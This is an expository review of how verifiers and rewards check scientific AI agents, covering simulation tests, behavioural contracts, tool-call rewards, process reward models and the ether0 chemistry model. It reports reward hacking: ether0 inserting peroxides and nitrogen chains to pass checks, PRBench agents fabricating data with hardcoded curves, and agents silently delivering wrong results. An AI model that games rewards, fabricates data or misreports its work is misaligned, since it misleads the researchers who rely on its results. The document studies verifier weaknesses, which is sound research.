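*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a pipeline of language-model agents that turns a written request into a finished MOOSE simulation. It covers grain growth in copper, in which larger crystals (grains) grow while smaller ones vanish, and spinodal decomposition, in which a uniform alloy of iron and chromium separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions. A final agent, the Skeptic, accepts a run only if it passes every test that applies.

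| Process | Test | What the result must show |
|---|---|---|
| Grain growth | Completion | The run reaches its planned end time |
| Grain growth | Monotonicity | The number of grains, N, never rises |
| Grain growth | Starting state | The initial N matches the requested number |
| Grain growth | Scaling | 1/N rises in a straight line over time (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit) |
| Grain growth | Temperature | Across several runs, growth speeds up with temperature along the expected curve |
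| Separation | Mass | Total chromium drifts by at most one part in 100,000 |
| Separation | Energy | Total free energy falls overall |
| Separation | Composition | The two kinds of region approach their known equilibrium compositions |

### What conservation of mass leaves open

With c as the local fraction of chromium, the alloy model solves

∂c/∂t = ∇ · (M∇w)

where M is the mobility, which sets how fast atoms move, and w is the chemical potential, whose differences from place to place drive them. Integrating over the simulated square gives the rate at which total chromium changes:

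d/dt ∫ c dV = ∮ M∇w · n dS = 0

The boundary integral vanishes because the square is periodic, so whatever leaves through one side enters through the opposite one. The mass test can therefore detect a stray source of chromium, and usually also an equation that lets each point change its composition without exchanging atoms with its neighbours. It cannot detect a wrong value of M, because the integral is zero for every M. Likewise, a simulation of gas diffusing in a sealed box can conserve mass exactly even if the diffusivity is ten times too high.

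The other two tests miss a wrong mobility as well. The free energy F changes at the rate

dF/dt = −∫ M |∇w|² dV

which cannot be positive as long as M is positive. Multiplying M by ten everywhere has the same effect as running the clock ten times faster, so the alloy goes through the same patterns and ends with the same compositions. This separation makes some steels brittle at around 500 °C, and an engineer who relied on the faulty model would expect the damage ten times too early.

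The equations imply the following results for four possible faults:

| Fault | Mass | Energy | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stray source of chromium | Fails | May pass | May pass |
| The free energy of a different alloy | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A start at 50% chromium instead of 46.8% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A mobility ten times too high | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The third fault passes because the mass test compares the total with its starting value, not with the requested value. The fault also leaves the final compositions unchanged, although the chromium-rich regions would fill about 45% of the alloy instead of 39%. If these tests set a reward, the fourth fault could even raise a policy's reward, since an alloy that separates faster is more likely to finish before the run ends.

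In Manna and colleagues' iron–chromium run, total chromium drifted by 6.28 parts per million and free energy fell by 0.4%. The extreme compositions reached 23.9% and 82.6% chromium, compared with equilibrium values of 23.6% and 82.3%. These results are good evidence that the solver worked and that the free energy is right, but they provide no evidence about M.

Conservation of mass also does not reveal a coarse mesh, and the MooseBench verifier does not check for one. The weak form has to hold for every test function ψ, including the constant ψ = 1. The gradient of this constant is zero, so the term containing M drops out and total chromium stays constant on any fixed mesh, however coarse, apart from small solver errors. The drift of 6.28 parts per million therefore measures how precisely the solver solved its equations, not whether the cells were small enough to resolve the boundaries between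 regions.

### A scaling law with errors in both directions

Grain growth has no conserved total of this kind, so the Skeptic relies on an approximate law. In two dimensions,

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = k·t

where N₀ is the initial number of grains and k the growth rate. The test requires a positive k and a good fit, but it doesn't compare k with an expected value.

Because of a defect, the pipeline's input generator wrote placeholder constants instead of those for copper in four of the 25 benchmark tasks, which made the grain boundaries orders of magnitude too mobile. Three of these runs still passed this test, fitting the law with an R² of 0.92, and the fourth just missed the threshold at 0.899. The pipeline rejected the three that passed only because they did not run to completion.

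Some runs that look sound also fail the scaling test. Of the 25 tasks, 19 ran to completion and 15 passed every test. The other four failed the scaling test, with R² values between 0.75 and 0.89, but none had a known error in its physics, and Manna and colleagues describe them as coarsening correctly.

The reason is that the law describes averages over many grains. Expert-written inputs with 15 grains gave an R² of 0.75 at 450 K and 0.80 at 600 K, so the test would reject them too. At 300 K the grains correctly stay unchanged throughout the simulation, but then k is not positive. In a separate set of 1,000 runs, 20 of the 40 that started with 20 grains at 500 K gave a usable fit, compared with all 40 that started with 200 grains. A reward based on this test would favour high-temperature simulations with many grains, whatever the user wanted.

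The temperature test has a similar weakness. The logarithm of k should fall in a straight line against 1/T, with a slope set by the activation energy, the barrier that atoms must overcome to move. In one demonstration the points fitted a line closely (R² of 0.994), but the slope gave a barrier of 0.296 eV instead of the 0.23 eV specified in the input. The cause was again the small number of grains, and the set of 1,000 runs brought the estimate to 0.228 eV. Even a correct slope does not test the constant that multiplies all the rates.

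Only the starting-state test refers directly to the request, and it seems to have missed a clear mismatch in the number of grains. Five prompts specified between 40 and 200 grains, but the published results list 30 initial grains for all five, and the Skeptic accepted them. This may be because the test takes the requested number from the pipeline's own plan. An error in the plan would then go unnoticed, much as errors in the models' own contracts did in MooseBench.

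### Required behaviour as a contract

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Executable Models*, tests models against what a particular request demands. The models are in Modelica, a language in which engineers describe a physical system by its equations and leave the order of calculation to the software. In 50 of the benchmark's 232 tasks, an agent builds a model from a written brief, and the evaluation has three main stages:

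| Stage | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Model check | The software can assemble the equations into a valid model |
| Simulation | The model runs and produces curves over time |
| Behavioural contract | The curves have the required properties in the chosen scenarios |

The agent never sees the contract and cannot revise its work after the evaluator's verdict. For each contract, Wang confirmed that a known valid answer passed and that deliberately wrong but runnable variants failed. This tests for both false negatives and false positives, but it covers only the mistakes that someone thought to try.

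Wang compared Claude Code, a general coding agent, with Wang's own system, Pufibara. Both are harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools and tracks its work. Each used Claude Sonnet 5 on 38 hard model-building tasks. Claude Code submitted 21 models that ran but failed the contract, while Pufibara submitted four. All 25 would have earned a reward based only on whether the model ran.

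Pufibara keeps a list of requirements and links every simulation result to the version of the model that produced it. If a run shows that a pressure settles in time and the agent then edits the model, the result stays on record but the requirement reopens. This should stop an agent from relying on outdated evidence. However, we cannot tell from the comparison whether this feature accounts for the difference in results, because the harnesses also differ in prompts, tools and handling of context. Wang ran each task once per harness and did not remove features one at a time.

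The gap in correct models is also smaller than the gap in silent failures. Across all 50 model-building tasks, Pufibara passed 32 and Claude Code passed 26. Pufibara had 14 failures beyond those already counted, and Claude Code had three. These were either failures on the 12 easier tasks or failures of another kind, such as a model that did not run or was never submitted. A user may still prefer a model that visibly fails to one that runs and gives wrong answers.

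The benchmark's 132 repair tasks have no behavioural contract. A repaired model needs only to keep its interface, pass the model check and simulate. With Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code passed 125 of these tasks and Pufibara 131, but the passing repairs could include some that got the model running by changing its physics. When a task has a contract, a pass shows only that the model behaves as required in the contract's scenarios. A policy trained repeatedly on the same few scenarios could learn to produce the right curves only in those.

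*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) applies such checks while the simulation is being built. Its agent constructs a finite element model in steps and keeps a step only if the code runs and the model meets the criteria stated for that step, such as the type of element or the direction of a load. An engineer approves the plan first, which gives some protection against a wrong specification, but in the trials another language model played the engineer. The system passed 16 of 18 runs.

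### Search guided by an oracle

Tests can also guide a model while it works on a problem, without any training. *Execution-Grounded Agents* (2026) describes Oracle-Guided Trajectory Search, in which a language model proposes several candidate programs and a deterministic scientific program, the oracle, evaluates each one. The oracle reports execution errors, numerical results outside a set tolerance, and violations of invariants. The search then continues from the candidate with the most informative feedback.

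The evaluation uses 50 scientific coding tasks and a reproduction of the 2014 ATLAS Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge, a contest based on simulated particle collisions. Code for the challenge can run without errors even if it ignores the weights attached to simulated events or treats the codes for missing values as real measurements. The oracle approach raised the pass rate of Llama-3.1-70b, an open-weight model, from 58% to 84%.

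The method uses terms from reinforcement learning, but the model's weights stay the same, so solving one problem does not make it better at the next. The same kind of oracle guides the search and scores the outcome, so the 84% is the rate at which the search satisfied the oracle, including any false positives.

More searching makes such errors more common. Suppose a model cannot solve a task, but one in 20 of its wrong programs is a false positive. A single attempt passes 5% of the time, but a search over ten independent attempts passes about 40% of the time, even though none of the programs is correct. Testing the final programs on constraints that the search never used would show how much of the gain from searching is real.

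The variation in scores between candidates with the same type of error was a better guide to when the search would beat sequential repair, in which the model keeps revising a single program. The type of error was a poor guide.

### When the model runs the tests itself

A model with access to a solver can also choose its own tests. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works, using 32 short programs that solve standard equations, such as the heat and wave equations, and a faulty copy of each that still ran. Further copies with changed comments and variable names brought the total to 256 programs. Two Gemini models first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as modifying and running the program or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict.

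Running the code improved accuracy most for the models that had judged it least accurately by reading alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off gained 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash on its high reasoning setting had already judged 93% of the programs correctly by reading, and it gained 1.9 points.

A correct verdict did not always mean the model had found the fault. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, correctly rejected a faulty program, 31% of its explanations named none of the actual defects and 21% made a false claim about the code. In one example with reasoning off, the fault was a reversed sign in the line that updates the solution. The agent rejected the program after the output turned into invalid numbers, but attributed the failure to a shock-speed calculation that was correct. Rewarding the verdict alone would reinforce this misdiagnosis, and a repair based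 on it would change the wrong line.

Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one real defect every time and made false claims in only 3% to 5% of cases. These figures come from another language model acting as judge. A human expert agreed with the judge about false claims in 18 of 20 sampled explanations. The judge was stricter in the other two, so the 21% figure may be slightly too high.

The stronger model could still choose a test that missed the fault. In one wave simulation with a spurious force, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the program valid because the saved values matched the values it expected within tolerance. This test was quantitative but did not target the force. Because the force violated conservation laws, one of the standard invariant tests might have detected it. Many of the faults in the experiment were also fairly easy to detect, since they made the output grow without limit or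 produce invalid numbers. The models had no user request to compare the simulations with, so the results do not show whether they would notice a plausible but wrong material constant.

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the harder task of reproducing the numerical results of 30 physics papers from scratch. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, with 78% for understanding the methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced a paper. The tests date from March 2026 and newer models would probably do better, but the errors show why a clean run is weak evidence of correct results.

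Many of the mistakes raised no error message. One agent omitted a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a simulated light pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left almost nothing in the time window of interest. Another replaced the coupled equations for an atomic nucleus with a simpler model. The model's total binding energies and radii were reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. A test of only the totals could easily have passed it.

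When results looked wrong or were missing, the agents almost never worked backwards to find the cause. Qiu and colleagues rarely saw them compare values with known limits, try a special case with an exact solution or test a small part of the code separately. An external verifier can run such checks every time, which is a good reason not to leave them to the model.

Some agents fabricated data. In one task, the code that produced the figures bypassed the simulation and used exponential curves with fixed constants, although the instructions prohibited hardcoded results. An invented curve can fit a scaling law perfectly, so a verifier that tests results also needs to run the simulation or confirm in some other way that the data came from it.

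## Successful tool calls as evidence for an answer

Many scientific agents call tools while reasoning, to look up a value or run a calculation, and base their answers on the results. A call that returns a value shows only that the tool accepted the input, so it should not be counted as evidence for the answer.

Suppose a question asks for the molecular weight of (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol. One tool converts the name into an identifier in the PubChem database, 612298, and another converts the identifier into a weight, 217.06 g/mol. An agent can go wrong in three ways without triggering an error:

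| Error | Example | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent asks for the exact mass, which counts only the commonest isotopes | 215.98, a correct exact mass |
| Wrong parameter | The agent swaps two digits of the identifier | The weight of some other compound |
| Right output misread | The agent reports the weight in kg/mol | 217.06, the correct weight in g/mol |

Such errors are common even in agents that check their own work. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a self-checking data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

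### Votes weighted by a checking program

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model samples many solutions to each question, the most common answer becomes the target, and each solution that agrees with the target gets a reward of 1. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool to weight the vote. For each solution, a second language model reads the question and the solution and writes a short Python program to compute the answer. If the program's output equals the solution's answer, the solution counts as verified and gets ω votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the target.

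Take eight solutions, five of which give answer A and three answer B. None of the A solutions passes its check, but two of the B solutions do. With ω = 5, the value that worked best, the vote changes as follows:

| Answer | Solutions | Verified | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 × 5 = 11 |

Under GRPO, each B solution now has an advantage of +1.29 and each A solution −0.77, whereas with the plain vote each A solution would have had +0.77 and each B solution −1.29. The third B solution gets the same advantage as the other two even though it failed its check, because the reward depends only on the answer.

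Liao and colleagues tested this on three sets of mathematics problems, of which AIME 2024 is the hardest and MATH-500 the easiest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their five models:

| Model | Problems | Before training | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
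| Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 50.4 | 88.4 | 89.5 |

The weighted vote scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. On MATH-500 the margins are only one or two points, mostly less than the spread between runs. The gains on AIME are larger, but that set has just 30 problems. None of the trained models has more than 4 billion parameters.

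Running code accounts for only part of the improvement. When the second model judged Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions without executing anything, the AIME score rose from 15.8 to 18.3. With execution, it reached 20.8. Giving verified solutions extra votes worked better than counting only those solutions, because the checks were right about a solution only 73% of the time. Giving the policy itself access to Python, with a plain vote over the results, made the policy perform worse. Liao and colleagues attribute this to faulty tool use adding to the errors in reasoning.

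### When the check shares the mistake

The Python interpreter is deterministic, but a language model writes the program from the same question the policy answers, and it can misread that question in the same way. Suppose the question is how much of an 8 g radioactive sample decays in nine days if its half-life is three days. The answer is 7 g, since 1 g remains. Five solutions give 7 g, while three give 1 g, the result of misreading the question as how much remains.

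If the verifier misreads the problem in the same way, it computes 8 × 0.5³ and its program prints 1. It then verifies all three wrong solutions and none of the right ones, so the wrong answer wins by 15 votes to 5, whereas 7 g would have won the plain vote. The program runs without error and its arithmetic is correct, but the check replaces a correct target with a wrong one.

A similar mistake can occur with a logic solver. Liao and colleagues also used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, with a verifier that translates each puzzle into constraints for the solver Z3. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are of different types. The solution is that A is a knave and B is a knight. If the verifier wrote "the same type" instead of "different types", Z3 would still find a consistent solution, but with the roles reversed. The method still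 solved 78.5% of these puzzles correctly, against 48.6% for the plain vote, presumably because short puzzles are easy to translate.

To make its check more independent, the verifier is instructed not to assume that the solution is correct, to prefer computing from the question, and not to print a fixed value. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often failed to follow these instructions. In one case it wrote some reasoning as comments and then printed the solution's own answer, 1, which guarantees a match. With this verifier, the average score across the three problem sets was 14.3%, below the 15.7% of the plain vote.

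Using a different model as the verifier might reduce shared mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B reached 16.7% on AIME when it checked its own solutions and 20.8% when a separate coding model checked them. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the separate model added only 0.2 points.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked agents to write finite element code and studied 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code. In 28.5% of these runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. More often, the tests covered too few cases (73.1%) or relied on generic consistency checks (70.3%), and many runs had several of these problems. Language models classified the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, 28.5% is not the rate for all runs.

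In a trial they describe as exploratory, Hamdi and colleagues also gave the coding and the testing to separate agents. All three attempts succeeded 88.8% of the time, while no single-agent set-up exceeded 78.8%. Separate agents can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way, but the tester does not start from the coder's interpretation.

### Rewards read off a reference chain of calls

When a question comes with a reference solution, no model has to write the check. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions that each come with a validated "gold chain", a record of the correct tool calls, their arguments and the values they returned. The chains average 3.15 calls. The tools include functions from RDKit, the chemistry toolkit that other projects use to score generated molecules.

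The main reward compares the policy's calls with the gold chain. A call matches only if both the tool and the arguments are right. Precision P is the share of the policy's calls that match, and recall R is the share of gold calls that the policy made. The reward combines them in an F1 score and rescales it to run from −1 to 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
reward = 2 · F1 − 1

In the molecular weight example, an agent that finds the right identifier but mistypes it in the second call has one match out of two. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so its reward is 0, whereas a reward for clean execution would have given it the maximum score.

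The tool itself catches only some wrong parameters. In one training run, the policy wrote an argument's name with a space instead of an underscore, received an error message and corrected the call. But a wrong identifier under the right argument name is a valid input. Declaring the type of each input helps catch cruder mistakes. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) declares input types for 1,780 scientific tools, so a program can reject a protein structure where a tool expects a number. Type checking cannot distinguish a melting point from a boiling point, because both are decimal numbers.

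The precision term was essential. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the policy learned to call almost everything. It averaged 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. Its recall was 98%, the highest of any version, but in 97% of cases it used up its budget without giving an answer. A policy that makes 18 calls to cover a gold chain of three has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so its F1 reward is −0.43. With the F1 reward, the average fell to about three calls and every run ended with an answer.

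This reward catches wrong tools and wrong parameters, even when the calls run cleanly. It does not catch a misread output, because it never looks at the final answer. The effect may be visible in one of the three models. The table compares each model after supervised training on worked examples with the same model after further reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training | Tool choice (F1, %) | Answers judged correct (%) |
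|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised | 93.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plus reinforcement learning | 95.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 94.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plus reinforcement learning | 95.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 93.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plus reinforcement learning | 95.7 | 68.0 |

Llama's tool calls and the values they returned improved, but it answered 11 fewer of the 200 test questions correctly. An older system that used final-answer scores to guide its search and training reached 72.3% with the same base model, although it chose tools less accurately. This fits the idea that the reward doesn't account for how the policy reports its results. However, the other two models improved on both measures, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, so the drop could be partly noise.

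Dariani and colleagues tried adding an answer reward that required every value from the gold chain to appear exactly as written, so an answer of 217.1 would not match 217.06. Of the numerical values, 57% matched exactly and 92% were within 1%, so most of the apparent misses were false negatives. Training with this reward was the least stable of the F1 versions.

Gold chains can also go out of date. Ten of the 55 tools query live web services, and some answers, such as whether a compound has a patent, change over time. Dariani and colleagues dropped 57 of the 1,623 training questions because their chains no longer gave the recorded values. Some questions also have more than one valid route, so an agent that calculates a molecular weight from the formula gets no credit for that call if the gold chain looks it up in a database.

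### Judging each step without running it

Where no gold chain exists, a trained model can evaluate the calls. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for scientific tool use. It evaluates whether the agent chose a suitable tool, called it correctly and interpreted the output correctly, so in principle it covers all three errors. But it combines these into a single score per step, so the policy gets no signal about which of the three went wrong.

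The training labels come from a two-stage process. First, steps whose code crashes or whose search finds nothing get a negative label. Then a model continues from each remaining step several times, and the step gets a positive label only if enough of the continuations reach the known final answer. In this second stage, a language model also checks the choice of tool, the arguments and the use of the output. A successful tool call is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a positive label. A correct step can still get a negative label if the model usually fails later.

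Once trained, Sci-PRM reads the code without running it. This saves time because some scientific tools depend on slow external servers. On a set of protein questions, judging a step took 0.76 seconds, compared with 283 seconds when the judge could execute the code. Accuracy was 76% without execution and 86% with it.

Zhao and colleagues report that general-purpose models are much worse at judging tool steps than other steps. GPT-5-Mini has an F1 of 0.53 on tool steps and 0.83 on the rest. Sci-PRM does only slightly better on tool steps, at 0.56, and also has 0.83 on the rest. Much of this gap arises because correct tool steps are rare. Only 27% of tool steps have a positive label, against 78% of other steps, so random guessing scores 0.35 on tool steps and 0.61 on the rest.

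The judge, Sci-PRM, classifies 72% of tool steps correctly, but rejecting every tool step would achieve 73%. Of the tool steps it approves, 52% are labeled negative. Its approvals still provide some information, since it approves 67% of the steps labeled positive and only about 27% of those labeled negative.

Even this weak signal seems useful for training. The table shows the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters after reinforcement learning with different rewards:

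| Test | Before | Final answer only | Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols (BioProBench) | 61.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemistry (ChemBench) | 60.1 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Proteins and molecules (Mol-Instructions) | 37.5 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

Only the last difference is large. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to feedback on intermediate steps, which matters most in long solutions.

A successful search also needs checking. In one Sci-PRM example, an agent retrieved a paper about a pattern of southern winds, along with a valid DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) that belonged to a paper about water vapour. Two general-purpose models accepted the citation, as would a check that the DOI exists, but Sci-PRM rejected it.

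### A student project on gene-expression analysis

A judge that can run code has a better chance of finding such errors. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to draw a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran and reported that it had saved the image, but the zone was missing. A general-purpose judge marked the step correct. The paper's own judge, DataPRM, can run code to inspect the data and intermediate results before scoring a step.

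Ma (2026), in *SciencePRM*, a student project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford, asks whether a reward should also check the scientific method. The agents analyse gene-expression data, which record how active thousands of genes are in a sample. They write Python one step at a time and end with a number, such as how many genes differ between two groups. Ma compared three rewards:

| Reward | What earns credit |
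|---|---|
| Outcome | A correct final answer |
| Execution | As above, plus steps that run, use the real data and produce an output |
| Validity | As above, plus steps that satisfy six rules about method |

One rule concerns normalisation. For technical reasons, a machine counts more RNA molecules in some cells than in others. If a gene has 20 counts out of 10,000 in one cell and 10 out of 5,000 in another, the raw counts differ twofold, but the gene's share is the same. Analysts therefore rescale the counts, for example to a total of 10,000 per cell, and usually take logarithms. Ma's validator inspects the variables in the agent's Python session and gives a score of 0 if the agent runs a test that needs a normalised table before one exists. The table must exceed a minimum size, so a small dummy array doesn't satisfy the rule. But the table only has to exist, so an agent could create one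 and still run the test on the raw counts.

Another rule concerns multiple testing. If an analyst tests 20,000 genes and none of them really differs, about 1,000 will still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method corrects for this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ (k/m) · q

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It then accepts the k genes with the smallest p-values. The validator gives 0 if the agent ran tests but never applied a recognised correction. It could miss an agent that first picks the 100 smallest p-values and corrects only those. This sets m to 100 instead of 20,000 and makes the threshold 200 times too lenient.

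Ma trained each version for 60 steps with three random seeds and tested it on 24 new tasks. The learned version in the table replaces the six rules with a small language model that scores each step. This model writes a program to probe the agent's work, but the program is never run.

| Reward | Start (%) | Best (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12.5 | 55.6 | 38.9 |
| Execution | 22.2 | 50.0 | 20.8 |
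| Validity, rules | 26.4 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| Validity, learned | 15.3 | 52.8 | 36.1 |

Ma's main result is that the validity rules beat the execution reward by 12.5 points at the end of training. At their best, however, the validity rules were 5.6 points behind, and the outcome reward finished ahead of both. All versions started from the same model, yet their starting scores differ by up to 14 points, so the 12.5-point gap could easily be noise.

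Rewards for individual steps did have the clear practical advantage of giving a training signal more consistently. On hard tasks, all the sampled solutions often fail, so the outcome reward gives no signal. It produced an update in only about 37 of the 60 training steps, while the execution and validity rewards produced one in all 60.

Ma also tested the trained models on a separate biology benchmark, where a language model grades the whole analysis. Scores were 52% with the learned validity reward, 48% with the validity rules, 45% with the execution reward and 25% with the outcome reward. But a model trained with a learned judge that failed to give a readable score on 98% of steps reached 43%. Its reward contained almost no information about step quality, so good supervision is unlikely to explain most of the lead over the outcome reward.

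## Molecules that pass the chemistry software but make no chemical sense

Chemistry software can confirm almost instantly that a molecule has the right atoms and a permitted number of bonds, but the molecule may still be unstable or impossible to make. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained a language model on rewards from such software and recorded how it exploited the limits of these checks. The model, ether0, comes from the research laboratory FutureHouse. It has 24 billion parameters and a training set of 640,730 problems.

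The project worked well by the standards of mid-2025, and ether0 beat much larger general-purpose models at designing molecules. This took a long series of repairs to the reward, because each new version of the check allowed another kind of useless answer.

### What RDKit checks

The policy writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, atoms written side by side are bonded, parentheses mark branches, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`. The string usually omits hydrogen atoms because software can work them out from each atom's valence, the number of bonds it normally forms. Carbon forms four, nitrogen three and oxygen two.

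RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, reads the string and builds a graph of atoms and bonds. Most of ether0's rewards depend on questions that it can answer exactly from this graph:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Syntax | `C1CC` opens a ring and never closes it |
| Valence | `CC(C)(C)(C)C` gives one carbon five bonds |
| Formula | `CCO` has one oxygen, but the request was for two |
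| Functional groups | `COC` is an ether, but the request was for an alcohol |
| Identity | `CCCO` has the same atoms as `CC(C)O` in a different arrangement |

Functional groups are small arrangements of atoms, such as the OH of an alcohol, that largely determine how a molecule reacts. For the identity check, RDKit first rewrites each string in a standard form, so `OCC` and `CCO` both count as ethanol.

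None of these checks involves energy, so they cannot show that a molecule is stable. `NNNNNN`, a chain of six nitrogen atoms, has correct syntax and normal valences, but a chemist would expect it to fall apart. The checks also don't cover how to make the molecule or whether it is poisonous or useful.

### From a molecule to a reward

One of ether0's tasks specifies a formula and up to three functional groups. Suppose the request is for a molecule with the formula C3H8O3 that contains an alcohol. The reward is

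r = format × accuracy

where format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 if the molecule satisfies the request. In the first phase of reinforcement learning, when separate copies of the model trained on different tasks, a molecule with the right formula but the wrong groups received 0.5. Without any check on plausibility, four possible outputs would score as follows under GRPO:

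| Output | Formula | Alcohol | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `OCC(O)CO` (glycerol) | C3H8O3 | yes | 1 | +0.90 |
| `OCCOOC` (a peroxide) | C3H8O3 | yes | 1 | +0.90 |
| `COOCOC` (another peroxide) | C3H8O3 | no | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| `CC(O)CO` (propylene glycol) | C3H8O2 | yes | 0 | −1.51 |

Glycerol is a common ingredient in food and soap. Peroxides contain two oxygen atoms joined by a weak bond, and small ones can explode. The update reinforces glycerol and the first peroxide equally. It discourages propylene glycol, a stable solvent with one fewer oxygen atom than glycerol, five times as strongly as it discourages the second peroxide.

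### Exact checks and learned predictors

Not all of ether0's verifiers are exact. They fall into three groups:

| Verifier | Share of problems | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 68% | Matching a formula or functional groups, completing a cut-off SMILES string, converting a name into a structure, predicting a reaction's product |
| Learned predictor, with code | 29% | Changing a molecule's solubility, planning a synthesis |
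| Answer key | 3% | Multiple-choice questions on properties such as smell and toxicity |

Even a check that software computes exactly can accept the wrong molecule. In one task, the policy has to work out the structure of a natural compound from its formula and some facts about the organism that makes it. These clues do not determine a single structure, so the reward accepts any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the true one. RDKit computes this similarity as the number of local fragments the two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either, much like the overlap measure for CAD solids.

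No formula gives the exact solubility of a molecule, so the reward uses a neural network, KDESol, to predict it. A typical request is to raise logS, the base-10 logarithm of solubility, by one, which makes the molecule ten times as soluble. KDESol is deterministic but sometimes wrong. Its errors are most likely on unusual molecules, which are the kind a policy produces when it searches for a high score.

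Narayanan and colleagues avoided learned predictors where they thought none was accurate enough. For properties such as smell, they gave the policy several molecules with measured properties and asked it to choose among them. This makes the grading reliable, but the policy cannot propose its own molecules in these tasks.

### Peroxides, hydrazines and nitrogen chains

The peroxides in the table are typical of what happened in training. Narayanan and colleagues found that the policy inserted peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms. A standard formula helps to explain why this is so easy. In an uncharged molecule made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen,

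rings + double bonds = (2C + 2 + N − H) / 2

where the letters stand for the number of atoms of each element and a triple bond counts as two double bonds. Oxygen does not appear in the formula. A policy that is one oxygen short can therefore insert an O into any single bond without disturbing the rest of the molecule. If it happens to choose a bond next to another oxygen, the result is a peroxide, and the atom count is still right.

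In *ether0* (2025), Narayanan, Braza and colleagues give C27H37N3O4 as an example of a request. Any answer needs 11 rings and double bonds, which already takes some planning. The four oxygens are the easy part if their position does not matter. (Some formulas have no answer at all. C3H10O2 would need −1 rings, so the researchers took their formulas from real molecules.)

The same trick works for nitrogen. Inserting NH adds one nitrogen and one hydrogen, which cancel in the formula, so the policy can repeat it to build a chain. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Automating Science* (2026), FutureHouse co-founder Andrew White recalled that the policy would put all the nitrogens in one part of the molecule and all the oxygens in another. It often produced chains of six nitrogens, which White told colleagues were impossible. One of them then sent him a new *Nature* paper reporting a six-nitrogen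 compound made under extreme conditions. White still regarded the policy's versions as reward hacking, because nothing in the reward favoured molecules that someone could make.

Hydrazines, which contain two nitrogens joined by a single bond, appeared in the solubility task because they raised the predicted solubility. The prediction may have been right, since these groups bond well with water. But many hydrazines are toxic or reactive, so adding them is a poor way to improve a drug. A perfectly accurate predictor would not have prevented this, because the request left out most of what a chemist would want.

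The team first tried to block such answers with handwritten rules, learned models and an established score for drug-likeness, but the policy learned to get past all of them. Handwritten rules can also reject good molecules. A ban on four nitrogens in a row would stop the six-nitrogen chains but also exclude losartan, a common blood pressure drug with four adjacent nitrogens in a stable ring.

### A filter made from known molecules

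Narayanan and colleagues solved the problem by requiring that every part of a proposed molecule had already occurred in a real one. They collected molecules from large databases and kept those with evidence that someone had made them, such as a reported laboratory test. From each molecule they stored the rings and, for each atom, a fragment containing that atom and everything within two bonds of it. A new molecule passes only if all its rings and fragments are in the store.

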